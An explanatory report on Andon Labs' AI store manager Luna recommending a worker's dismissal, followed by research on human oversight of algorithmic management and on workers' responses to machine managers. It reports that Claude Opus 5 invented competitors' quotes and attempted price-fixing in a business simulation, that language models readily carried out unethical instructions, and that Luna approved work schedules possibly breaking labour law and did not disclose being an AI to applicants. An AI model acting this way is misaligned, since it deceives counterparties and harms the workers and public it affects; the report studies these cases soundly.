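3. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass. On one occasion the employee, working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another, the employee promised to arrive at 10.45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11.08.
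4. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, since it had no earlier formal step on file.
5. The same person told Luna that staff had already held several formal conversations with the employee offline. Given the constant lateness, they wanted Luna to think about whether the shop was really the right place for this worker. Petersson later called this a leading question.
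6. Luna went back over the record and recommended dismissal. It cited the lateness, misuse of the company card, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had suggested that the news should come in a conversation, which meant that a human would have to deliver it.

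The employee worked at least one more shift after the company approved the dismissal. They messaged Luna that they were stepping out, and the door camera showed the shop open and empty. Luna told them to come back at once. It then noted for the Board that the incident supported a separation "already greenlit".

Luna's first proposal followed the handbook, though press reports mostly treat it as a sign of weakness. Luna had no warning on file, and its policy did not allow dismissal without one. According to TechFeed, the conversations that Luna heard about in step five had included a written warning. So people at Andon Labs had been disciplining the employee themselves, although Luna was supposedly in charge, and their warning was missing from Luna's records. Once Luna knew about the warning, the policy did allow dismissal. Luna may have changed its recommendation because of this new fact,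 because the question hinted at the answer, or both. Andon Labs could test this by giving a model the fact without the question.

The reports disagree on some details. According to Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Sonnet 4.6, which Luna may have run on earlier, since Andon Labs has changed its model at least once. The company published the story on 14 August, but the dismissal took place in July or earlier, because News Anyway describes a late opening in July that followed it. TechFeed dates the shop's opening to April 2025, a year too early.

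### Who fired the worker

The headline of TIME's report, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), attributes the decision to the AI. So does an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026). There is some basis for this, since Luna wrote the rule, chose between dismissal and a final warning, and gave reasons that a person then accepted. Nobody had ordered it to recommend dismissal, and it could have stopped at the improvement plan.

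But people raised the matter, supplied the fact that made dismissal possible, hinted at the result, approved it and told the worker. Without them, the employee would probably have kept turning up late, because Luna had excused every earlier occasion. Andon Labs may not have needed Luna, however. Petersson says a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner, and the staff had already begun formal discipline. If Luna had insisted on the two-week plan, the staff could have accepted it, asked again or dismissed the worker anyway. Nobody knows which they would have done, so it is unclear whether Luna decided anything.

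Andon Labs could overrule the decision at every stage. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the company's stated policy is to intervene only if Luna does something illegal or unethical. Petersson said the company didn't need to intervene in this case because the dismissal was warranted. Yet it had already intervened twice, with the reminder and with the question, to make Luna stricter. Excusing a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical, so in practice Andon Labs also intervened when it thought Luna was managing badly.

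Andon Labs is also accountable for the decision. It was the legal employer, and Petersson defended the dismissal to reporters. Luna could explain its recommendation but would have lost nothing if it was wrong.

This arrangement would satisfy most of the guidelines and laws that reserve dismissal for a person. They are mainly meant to stop managers from approving whatever the software recommends. At Andon Market, a person who apparently wanted a dismissal seems to have influenced the software instead, by asking until it recommended one. An employer could use a model this way to make its own decision look like the neutral application of a policy. There is no evidence that Andon Labs meant to do so, and it published the exchange, which allows others to raise the question. A worker elsewhere would need to see the prompts as well as the recommendation to know who had made the decision.

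### The same case with seven models

Andon Labs wrote in its announcement, "Most models would have done the same." It had replayed the case three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The other two did so at most twice each, so between 12 and 16 of the 21 runs ended in a recommendation to dismiss. Someone on X then predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, would not fire anyone. Andon Labs tested this, and GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

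The company also replayed Luna's attempt to find a replacement. Among other warning signs, the applicant had changed jobs often, which the models treated as broad experience.

| Question put to the models | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the employee? | Yes in 12 to 16 |
| Hire the applicant? | Yes in 21 |
| Hire the applicant, after a reminder of what the last employee had done? | Check references first in 18 |
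| Hire the applicant, after a paid trial shift but with no referee reached? | Yes in 17 |

Andon Labs finally told Luna to confirm at least one reference before hiring. Luna couldn't, so the applicant did not get the job.

TechFeed reports that the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. Three runs are too few to establish this for any one model, because a model that recommends dismissal 80 per cent of the time will do so in all three runs about half the time. The hiring replays show more clearly how much a model's recommendation depends on what a person has just said. One reminder turned 18 of 21 recommendations from hiring to caution, and after the trial shift most runs went back to favouring hiring. If the dismissal replays included the leading question, they measure how models respond to a boss who seems to want someone dismissed.

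### An easy boss

Before the dismissal, Andon Labs had complained that its AI managers were too soft. According to its first report on them, Luna and Mona, the agent that runs its café in Stockholm, had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), from LobsterBlog, a newsletter written in the voice of an AI agent, adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. Luna also paid above the market rate and once offered to send an employee money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

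Luna's leniency did not always protect the staff. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. LobsterBlog states that this broke California's labour law. TechFeed says only that it may have, and that Andon Labs would be liable as the employer. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." It also failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise.

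Success gives a harsher account, reporting that Luna changed the handbook after camera footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and that it paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. Other accounts of Luna's hiring don't mention the pay gap, so it needs confirming. If the report is correct, the pay gap is a more serious failing than anything Luna did about lateness, and the staff could hardly have noticed it without comparing wages.

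The workers' views are mixed. Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told TIME that having an AI boss was disgusting and that he stayed because he needed the job, though he agreed that a human would probably have fired his colleague sooner. An unnamed part-timer told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him; he thought the colleague was unreliable and worried more that the shop was losing money. The shop has so few staff that the two interviews might be with the same person.

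The shop's balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186. Rent for five months comes to $37,500. If Luna paid it from that account, the rent accounts for nearly all of the fall, and sales roughly covered the shop's other costs, though Andon Labs attributes the fall partly to Luna's soft management and weak business sense. These figures are not enough to support the OECD monitor's claim that the AI's decisions caused significant financial harm.

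To anyone who thinks the real wrong is domination, Luna resembles the kind master in Pettit's example, because its staff had an easy time but did not control the power over them. Andon Labs could change the manager's character by changing the model. LobsterBlog reports that when the company gave models conflicts between staff and business, GLM 5.2 sided with the employees 63 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. A shop that switched from GLM 5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol would immediately have a noticeably tougher manager, even though the manager's name and the handbook stayed the same.

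### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its Swedish café in mid-April. To hire a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Mona had more trouble with suppliers, because many asked for a BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and that an AI cannot get. As a result, it signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall without looking for the cheapest offer.

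The staff corrected Mona often. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. The company's post, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), also mentions 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Few employees would do that to a human manager, so the shelf suggests that the baristas did not feel much under Mona's command.

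Even so, the café passed a labour inspection, which Petersson described to Fortune as one of the most striking moments of the project. This is evidence that a workplace with an AI manager can meet the legal standards an inspector checks, but it is weaker evidence about the manager itself, because Andon Labs had built in protections for the workers and had people available to fix problems. In San Francisco, Luna approved the seven-day weeks when nobody was checking.

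### Why the company did it, and what Petersson fears

Andon Labs describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". *Andon Labs*, its entry on the website of its investor Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and says that the company tests ways of controlling AI in businesses it runs itself. Petersson expects AI to become very capable while still needing people for physical work, so that many people will soon have an AI boss. On this view, it is better to find out how such bosses behave while they manage only three or four people, whose wages a company guarantees. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, a report for the local news site SFist, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the shop except to market the startup, and admits that covering the story helps it do so. Both views may be right. In a post quoted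 in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company was candid about the limits of its result, calling the dismissal "a single event" and acknowledging its own part in it.

The dismissal is also hard to reconcile with the company's view of humans in the loop. The humans were the only ones who noticed that the handbook was missing, and they knew about the earlier warning.

Petersson worries more about later models than about Luna. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals. If such models can also fire people, he said, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in." Andon Labs has some evidence for his claim about training from a simulation in which models run vending-machine businesses. Gizmodo reports that Claude Opus 5 made the most money in the simulation. The model also invented competitors' quotes to use in negotiations with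 suppliers, and tried to fix prices with rival models after first objecting that this was illegal. Andon Labs had earlier linked such dishonesty to training in business skills. Anthropic had left that training out of a previous model, which earned less.

The simulated businesses had no employees, so the test does not show how Opus 5 would treat staff. In the real shop, Luna was as easy-going as before when it ran on a newer model than the one that recommended the dismissal. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe", and it logged the delay as "no issue".

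## Whether human approval amounts to human control

At Andon Market, people had to prompt the software before it recommended a dismissal. Most guidelines address the reverse, in which software proposes a penalty and a person only has to agree. They rely on that person to notice when the software is wrong and stop it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green argued that people are usually unable to provide the oversight such policies require. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. After comparing what the policies expect with research on how people work with algorithms, Green found little reason to think that people could reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, and by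 letting agencies and vendors blame the official who approved the result when someone is hurt.

Employers are in a similar position. If one in ten of a program's flags is wrong, the company should perhaps fix the program or stop using it. But having a manager check the flags lets the company say it has already dealt with the problem.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right, yet they did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events that the computer did not point out (errors of omission) and followed its advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it (errors of commission).

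A warehouse manager makes an error of commission if she approves a penalty for slow picking when the maintenance log shows that the conveyor had stopped. She makes an error of omission if a picker is working through an injury and she does not notice because his rate is fine and the software has not flagged him. Requiring her to approve each penalty can at best prevent the first kind of error, since she sees only the cases that the software sends her.

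Relying on software that is usually right can be reasonable, as it was for the parcel driver who followed the suggested routes. But a manager who reviews the software's flags is there only to catch its mistakes, and she catches none if she approves every flag.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 hiring experiment, Kyra Wilson and three colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Some had help from a simulated AI set to favour particular racial groups. People who worked without AI, or with an unbiased one, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time, although the choice was always theirs. Taking a test of unconscious associations first helped a little, making participants up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The participants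 were judging strangers' CVs, and a manager who knows the worker might be harder to sway.

### Taking over from an AI agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on human intervention that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on its shopping site Taobao. For 302 of them, an AI agent handled the more standard chats while the worker supervised and could take over at any time. A monitoring program alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong, because nobody can watch several conversations closely at once. The other 345 workers answered every chat themselves.

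Chats were shorter with the agent, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But customers rated the chats assigned to the agent substantially lower, even though a person was available to step in.

Workers who took over from the AI agent kept up the quality of service when it had met a problem beyond its abilities, but did less well when it handed them a frustrated customer. They sent frustrated customers fewer messages and were slower to ask questions or suggest solutions. The handover often came only after the customer had become annoyed. Workers who stepped in earlier on their own judgement put in more effort afterwards.

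Alibaba paid workers per chat, whoever resolved it, so they had little financial reason to try hard with a difficult one. But that doesn't explain why they tried harder with technical problems than with unhappy customers. The supervisors also had other chats to answer, and gave those more attention than the control group did. An employer might consider that a worthwhile trade-off, but it means the agent's customers had to compete with other customers for the attention of the person who was supposed to protect them.

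These workers were helping customers, which is a different job from reviewing a penalty for a colleague, but the finding about timing probably applies to both. By the time a proposed dismissal reaches a manager, the picker may already have had several warnings and a bad month, and the manager has less chance of putting things right than when the first flag appeared.

### Little time, little information and someone to blame

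Even a manager who distrusts the software may end up approving whatever it proposes. If she has an hour a week to review 100 flags, she can spend 36 seconds on each. That is enough time to read a name and a score, but not to find out whether an aisle was blocked.

Sometimes the reviewer has relevant information but can do little with it. Two of the bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described applicants who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster. The bankers judged from experience that the automated refusal had left out something important, but they had few ways to add the context or change the result.

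Others can depart from the software but get into trouble for it. Two crew members at chain businesses told the same researchers that someone came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. One said that they obeyed it for a while after each telling-off, then went back to doing what they preferred. A supervisor who is checked on like this will probably overrule the software only when she thinks it matters enough.

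A manager also risks more by overturning a flag than by approving it. If she approves a wrong flag, the picker leaves and perhaps nobody ever finds out, but if she overturns a correct one and the picker stays slow, she can be held responsible. The safest course for her is to approve every flag, whatever she thinks of the software.

In 2026 Furkan Özdemir and three colleagues published a study of people in this position, *Caught in the Loop: How Algorithmic Management Disempowers Frontline Supervisors*. Lee and colleagues summarise its finding as an imbalance between authority and accountability, in which supervisors take the blame for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. This is a difficulty for the guidelines, because most employers would choose frontline supervisors to control the software.

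Some supervisors have more power than this. *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision* (Ozdemir, Alizadeh and Benlian, 2026) examines 14 real settings in which supervisors and software jointly direct, evaluate and discipline workers. The ways they share control vary enough that the paper uses six dimensions to classify them. Cheon and Erickson call Amazon managers "context probers" because part of their job is to find out why a worker's numbers look wrong. Their interviews contradict some media theorists' prediction that warehouse managers would lose their discretion altogether because people would trust a disinterested algorithm over a human supervisor. But the interviews were with workers, so they don't show what happens to an Amazon manager who excuses too many people.

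### Uber's reviewers in court

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Only one depended on whether people had really reviewed the closure of drivers' accounts, although lawyers often call all three the "robo-firing" case. Four drivers brought the case about account closures, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. The other two cases were about access to data. The Ola drivers, for example, asked about the company's "fraud probability score" and how it allocated journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*).

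Uber had closed the four drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. It told the court that its staff had checked the software's findings, and a lower court accepted this. But the appeal court held that, on the facts, the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The closures therefore counted as solely automated decisions, even though people had taken part in them.

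Two courts had considered the same reviewers and reached opposite conclusions, so it is evidently hard to tell from outside whether a review is genuine. The appeal court also tried to make such decisions easier to examine. It ruled that companies could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain them, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. But winning did not get the drivers an explanation quickly. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained the dismissal of two of them. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. (ADCU is a drivers' union that supported the case.)

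In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the authority found Uber had closed accounts with no human involvement at all between 2018 and 2022. The authority did not accuse Uber of using token reviewers. Uber's software suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers that these decisions were automated. CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for poor information and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States.

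Uber is appealing the fine. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had removed 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Uber told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago and that its process includes human reviews and appeals (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). The fine is not evidence of how good those reviews are.

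If both decisions stand, a company cannot let software close accounts on its own, and adding a reviewer who has no effect on the outcome does not change that. Neither decision establishes how to run a good review, although the first puts pressure on companies to keep evidence that their reviewers affect outcomes.

A newer case raises the question for decisions that nobody could review one at a time. In a collective claim that Rechtspraak lists as *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber breaks the same law by setting drivers' pay for each trip and allocating trips without human intervention. The court has not yet ruled on this, but in 2023 the appeal court counted assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions. A driver's earnings depend on how the app shares out all the trips, and any single trip matters little. If the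 foundation wins, people would have to control the formula that sets pay and allocates trips.

### A hundred flags

Companies could defend their reviewers by publishing how often they overturn the software. This is less informative than it sounds.

In a hypothetical warehouse, software flags 100 workers for a penalty, and 10 of the flags are wrong. One manager overturns 5 flags at random without looking at the files, perhaps because she knows that approving every flag would look bad. Another investigates and overturns 6 of the 10 wrong flags and none of the correct ones.

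| | Overturns 5% at random | Catches 60% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overturned | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong flags corrected | 0.5 on average | 6 |
| Correct flags overturned | 4.5 on average | 0 |
| Workers still wrongly penalised | 9.5 on average | 4 |

The second manager corrects 12 times as many errors as the first, who will correct none in about 58 per cent of such batches. They would look equally diligent in a published report, because their overturn rates are 5 and 6 per cent.

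A higher overturn rate is not necessarily better. A third manager who overturned 30 flags at random would have five times the careful manager's overturn rate but would correct only 3 errors on average, half as many as she would. And if the company improved its software until only 1 flag in 100 was wrong, the careful manager would overturn about 6 flags in every 1,000. Anyone who saw only that figure might think she was approving flags without checking them.

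The company still lacks the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which it can only measure if it knows which flags were wrong. It could investigate a sample of the flags that managers upheld. In a sample of 50, it would expect to find about 5 errors for the first manager and 2 for the careful one, a difference small enough to arise by chance.

A better test is to plant some false flags among the real ones, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. With 20 planted flags, the first manager would overturn about 1 and the careful one about 12. The company would have to make sure nobody carried out the planted penalties. The cases would also have to be realistic, because managers would soon learn to spot the fakes if, for example, every planted picker had a rate of zero.

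Counting successful appeals is also inadequate, because it misses everyone who never appeals. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system made a decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### Making approval count

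Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and still argue that employers have set oversight up badly, and that people given a fair chance can do it well. The doctors Lee and colleagues interviewed are the best example, because overriding the software was part of their job. One of them, a radiologist, still wanted more from the software, such as a warning when a scan differed from its training scans.

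Defenders of human approval therefore attach conditions to it. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use it when they should. European law also requires training and competence and, for people who oversee the systems that manage platform workers, protection from reprisal. Reviewers also need enough time. If an adequate check takes 15 minutes, a manager who receives 100 flags a week needs 25 hours to check them all, and an employer that allows her one hour leaves time for only four.

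A manager also needs protection from informal penalties, such as a reputation for being soft. One remedy would be to make her write a reason for approving a worker's penalty as well as for overturning one, so that approving everything is no longer the easy option. The worker could also challenge her reasons, though reviewers in a hurry might well paste in the same sentence each time.

Publishing overturn rates can help if the company also publishes the results of planted or audited cases. Breaking the figures down by site and reviewer would be even more useful. If one warehouse overturns 12 per cent of flags and another overturns none, somebody should ask why, though the reason may be that the second has better scanners.

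A good argument against letting people overrule everything is that it can disrupt other people's work. A supply-chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when workers ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else." This is a serious objection to letting each picker choose her own route, but it has much less force against letting managers overturn penalties, because doing so seldom disrupts anyone's work. An employer can therefore keep tight control of the routes and still give managers plenty of freedom over discipline.

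Case-by-case review also misses unfairness that only appears over time. A crew member at a multinational chain asked the researchers why, out of three people who started at 4.30, the same one was always at the bar. Each morning's rota might look reasonable to the manager who approved it, but to answer that question she would need months of rotas and the criteria used to draw them up.

Green proposed that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned human oversight will work. The public would then have a say. Applied to a warehouse, this would require the company to run something like the planted-flag test before the software affected anyone's shifts, and to show the results to the workers or their union. If its managers caught only 1 error in 20, the company could not use their approval as a reason to go ahead.

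That would be a much better guarantee than a signature, but it would cover only mistakes in applying the company's own rules. A manager who caught all 10 wrong flags would still approve penalties for the other 90 workers, including any who had missed a target that was set too high.

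## How people respond to a machine manager

Suppose a warehouse picker's tasks, target and pay stay the same, but her instructions now come from software instead of a supervisor. People who think nobody should take orders from a machine would say the change is important for her. Those who blame the employer's unchecked power would say little has changed, because the company has as much power over her as before. Those who judge an authority by how well it serves people would ask whether the instructions have got better or worse.

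Workers' reactions can't settle which of these moral views is correct. A worker may dislike an arrangement that does her no wrong, and a slave with a kind master may be content despite being wronged. But the views also rest partly on claims about how a machine manager affects people, such as the claim that its orders degrade them, and researchers can test those claims.

### One manager under two names

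The cleanest experiments keep the manager the same and change only what people believe about it. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, asked 202 Americans to think up a name for a coffee shop. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, commented on each person's first attempt and scored the second out of 50, with a $1 bonus for the best fifth. The researchers told half the participants that their manager was a person and the other half that it was an algorithm. They ran the study before ChatGPT's release and made everyone wait 20 seconds for a reply, so the model could pass for a person.

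Afterwards, participants who thought their manager was an algorithm rated their status in the company's eyes at 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.63 for those who thought their manager was human. They also gave the company lower ratings for treating them with politeness, dignity and respect, at 4.95 compared with 5.49. These gaps are 0.33 and 0.43 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. The second gap means that a random member of the "human manager" group would report more respect than a random member of the algorithm group about 62 per cent of the time.

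This is good evidence for part of the argument from dignity, because the two groups had the same manager and still felt differently about it. But the difference seems to come from what people assume about the job. In two of the team's other studies, participants assumed that work under an algorithm was simple, which helped to explain why they ranked it lower in status. They thought less of a colleague's job for the same reason. If that assumption is the cause, the loss of status might fade once surgeons and engineers had such managers too. Raveendhran advises employers to dispel the idea that AI manages only basic work, according to her business school, UVA Darden. Employers could do that without giving workers more decisions to make.

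Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, found no difference between human and algorithmic managers in the responses they measured. They hired 504 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to take a 100-item personality test. Either a researcher or an algorithm would judge whether each person had taken the test seriously and so earned a $1.30 bonus. About 64 per cent of each group took it seriously, and the groups reported similar motivation and autonomy. The next day, the researchers deliberately gave half of those who came back the wrong verdict. Serious workers who lost their bonus thought this unfair, about equally so whether they blamed a person or an algorithm.

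The two results are compatible. Dong and colleagues did not ask about status, and people may feel slightly looked down on and still work just as hard. The researchers warn that their result does not justify hiding from people that their manager is an AI, as Luna did with job applicants who didn't ask.

An AI manager's appearance can also affect how people rate it. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,505 people. Participants played an online puzzle game, and an AI manager appeared to award the best player a 50p bonus, but the winner was chosen at random. In the first experiment, which described the manager only in words, winning raised participants' ratings of the manager far more than describing it as competent did, and its gender made no detectable difference. In the second, the manager had a face,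 and participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy, mainly when they had won. Every manager was an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have judged a human differently. They do show that a company could make its AI manager more popular by changing its face, which is a reason not to treat popularity as proof of legitimacy.

### Who hands out the work

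Workers at a Chinese warehouse of the online retailer Alibaba preferred to get their work from a machine. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), by Bing Bai and four colleagues, reports a 15-day experiment there. A person handed half the pickers their lists of items to collect, and the other half scanned a barcode to get theirs. The same rule determined the lists in both groups.

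Pickers who scanned the barcode rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, more than twice the difference in respect found in the coffee-shop study. They also picked 15.6 to 17.9 per cent more efficiently, enough to take someone from 80 items an hour to about 93. The researchers acknowledge that their sample of 50 workers is small, but a second experiment with different workers gave similar results, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*.

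McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that pickers worry about fairness when a person hands out the lists, because some lists have heavier items or involve more walking. The machine removed that worry. This supports the employers' argument that workers may reasonably prefer software to a manager with favourites, although the person handing out the lists here had no favourites. The pickers also judged only a small part of what managers do, since nobody asked them whether a machine should set their target or cut their shifts.

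Bai and colleagues changed only what workers believed about who was assigning the work. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied an algorithm that actually took over the task from managers. Peru's environmental enforcement agency had 95 legal analysts working on 1,405 cases against companies in late 2023. Managers chose the cases for some analysts, and an algorithm chose them for the rest. Analysts finished about 40 per cent of cases on time when managers chose them, and about 5 percentage points fewer when the algorithm did. Fines and appeals were much the same in both groups, so the quality of the work does not seem to have changed.

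The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had no data on which analysts wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure. The agency had also run it before hiring 34 of them. Separately, the agency added suggested completion dates to randomly selected cases. The dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly where managers had chosen the cases.

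For followers of Raz, the Peruvian result matters more than the Alibaba one because the analysts' assignments were measurably worse. Pickers can think a process is fairer without receiving better instructions. The software helped more when it offered advice and left the assignments to managers. A better-informed algorithm, or one that managers could overrule, might have done better, but the study tested neither.

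### Lower pay without complaint

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and paid 382 players to make an iron pickaxe over three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the worker nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Some workers had a human manager, some had a human manager who saw an AI's recommendation, and the rest had one of two AI systems as their manager.

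| Manager | Average pay per round | Sense of fairness, compared with a human manager | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human with an AI's recommendation | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI using rules that people had defined | 18 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

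Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40 per cent less than those under a human, yet they did not report feeling clearly less fairly treated or less motivated. Workers tended to feel unfairly treated when a human manager rated their skill lower than they did themselves. Such a rating mattered less when it came from the rule-based AI, but it mattered again when a human delivered it after seeing that AI's recommendation. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to take a low rating from a machine as a sign of disrespect.

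The workers may have minded more than the averages suggest. The margin of error allows for a fall in perceived fairness about four-fifths as large as the one the harsher AI caused. The workers were also mostly young men who spent about 40 minutes on the task and couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't compare their pay as workers in a real warehouse would.

Still, the experiment shows why acceptance is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The researchers call their results "not good news", because anger at unfair pay helps stop employers from cutting pay. On the republican view, a company faces even fewer checks on its power when its workers blame nobody for a pay cut.

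Interviews with drivers suggest the same. Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing for seven years, found that many drivers liked working under an app, which kept giving them small choices such as whether to take the next trip. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), Cameron argues that these choices win drivers' consent while hiding deeper problems with the work. The drivers' enjoyment counts in the job's favour, but it gives them no say over the rate per mile.

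### Instructions to treat someone badly

If people feel less insulted by a machine, they may also feel less bound to obey it. Researchers tested this by asking 491 people to play a human-resources officer at a company that needed to save money. The participants first proposed a pay cut for a single parent who earned $38,500 a year. A supervisor, either a person or an AI program, then told them to make it $4,151, on the ground that single parents miss more work. Finally, the participants chose the actual cut. The researchers measured obedience as the share of the distance to the supervisor's figure that each person moved:

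obedience = (final cut − first cut) ÷ (supervisor's cut − first cut)

The average was 0.31 with a human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have raised it to about $1,977 for the human and $1,756 for the AI. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was slightly larger in a later experiment with 320 people who believed they were setting a real person's bonus, where the averages were 0.40 with the human and 0.29 with the AI.

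People may also resist some human bosses in this way. In another version, participants obeyed a human supervisor with little empathy or foresight about as much as they obeyed the AI. They were more obedient to a human whom the researchers described as compassionate and thoughtful. Giving the AI a human name and voice, and telling participants that it could feel emotions, made no difference to how much they obeyed it.

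Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also followed advice to behave morally less when it came from an AI. They worried less about what the AI would think of them. So people who resist immoral orders from a machine may not be taking a moral stand, since they seem to feel less answerable to software in general. This fits the argument that only beings who can answer to one another can give genuine orders, but it doesn't prove it, because people could be wrong about whom they must answer to. A picker who would lose shifts for disobeying might also comply even if she didn't feel answerable to the software.

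An employer who wanted to mistreat staff might still gain by using an AI manager, because the AI could be more obedient than a person. In experiments on delegation, language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far more likely than people to carry out plainly unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance, and newer models may behave differently. A human manager might refuse to single out parents for a pay cut, which would protect those parents better than slight reluctance among the staff below.

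### The machine or the monitoring

Suppose warehouse pickers who take orders from a scanner rate their stress at 7 out of 10, and pickers who take orders from a supervisor rate theirs at 5. The scanner also times every item, so the two groups differ in how closely they are monitored as well as in who or what gives the orders. If pickers whose supervisor timed them just as closely also reported 7, the monitoring would explain the whole gap.

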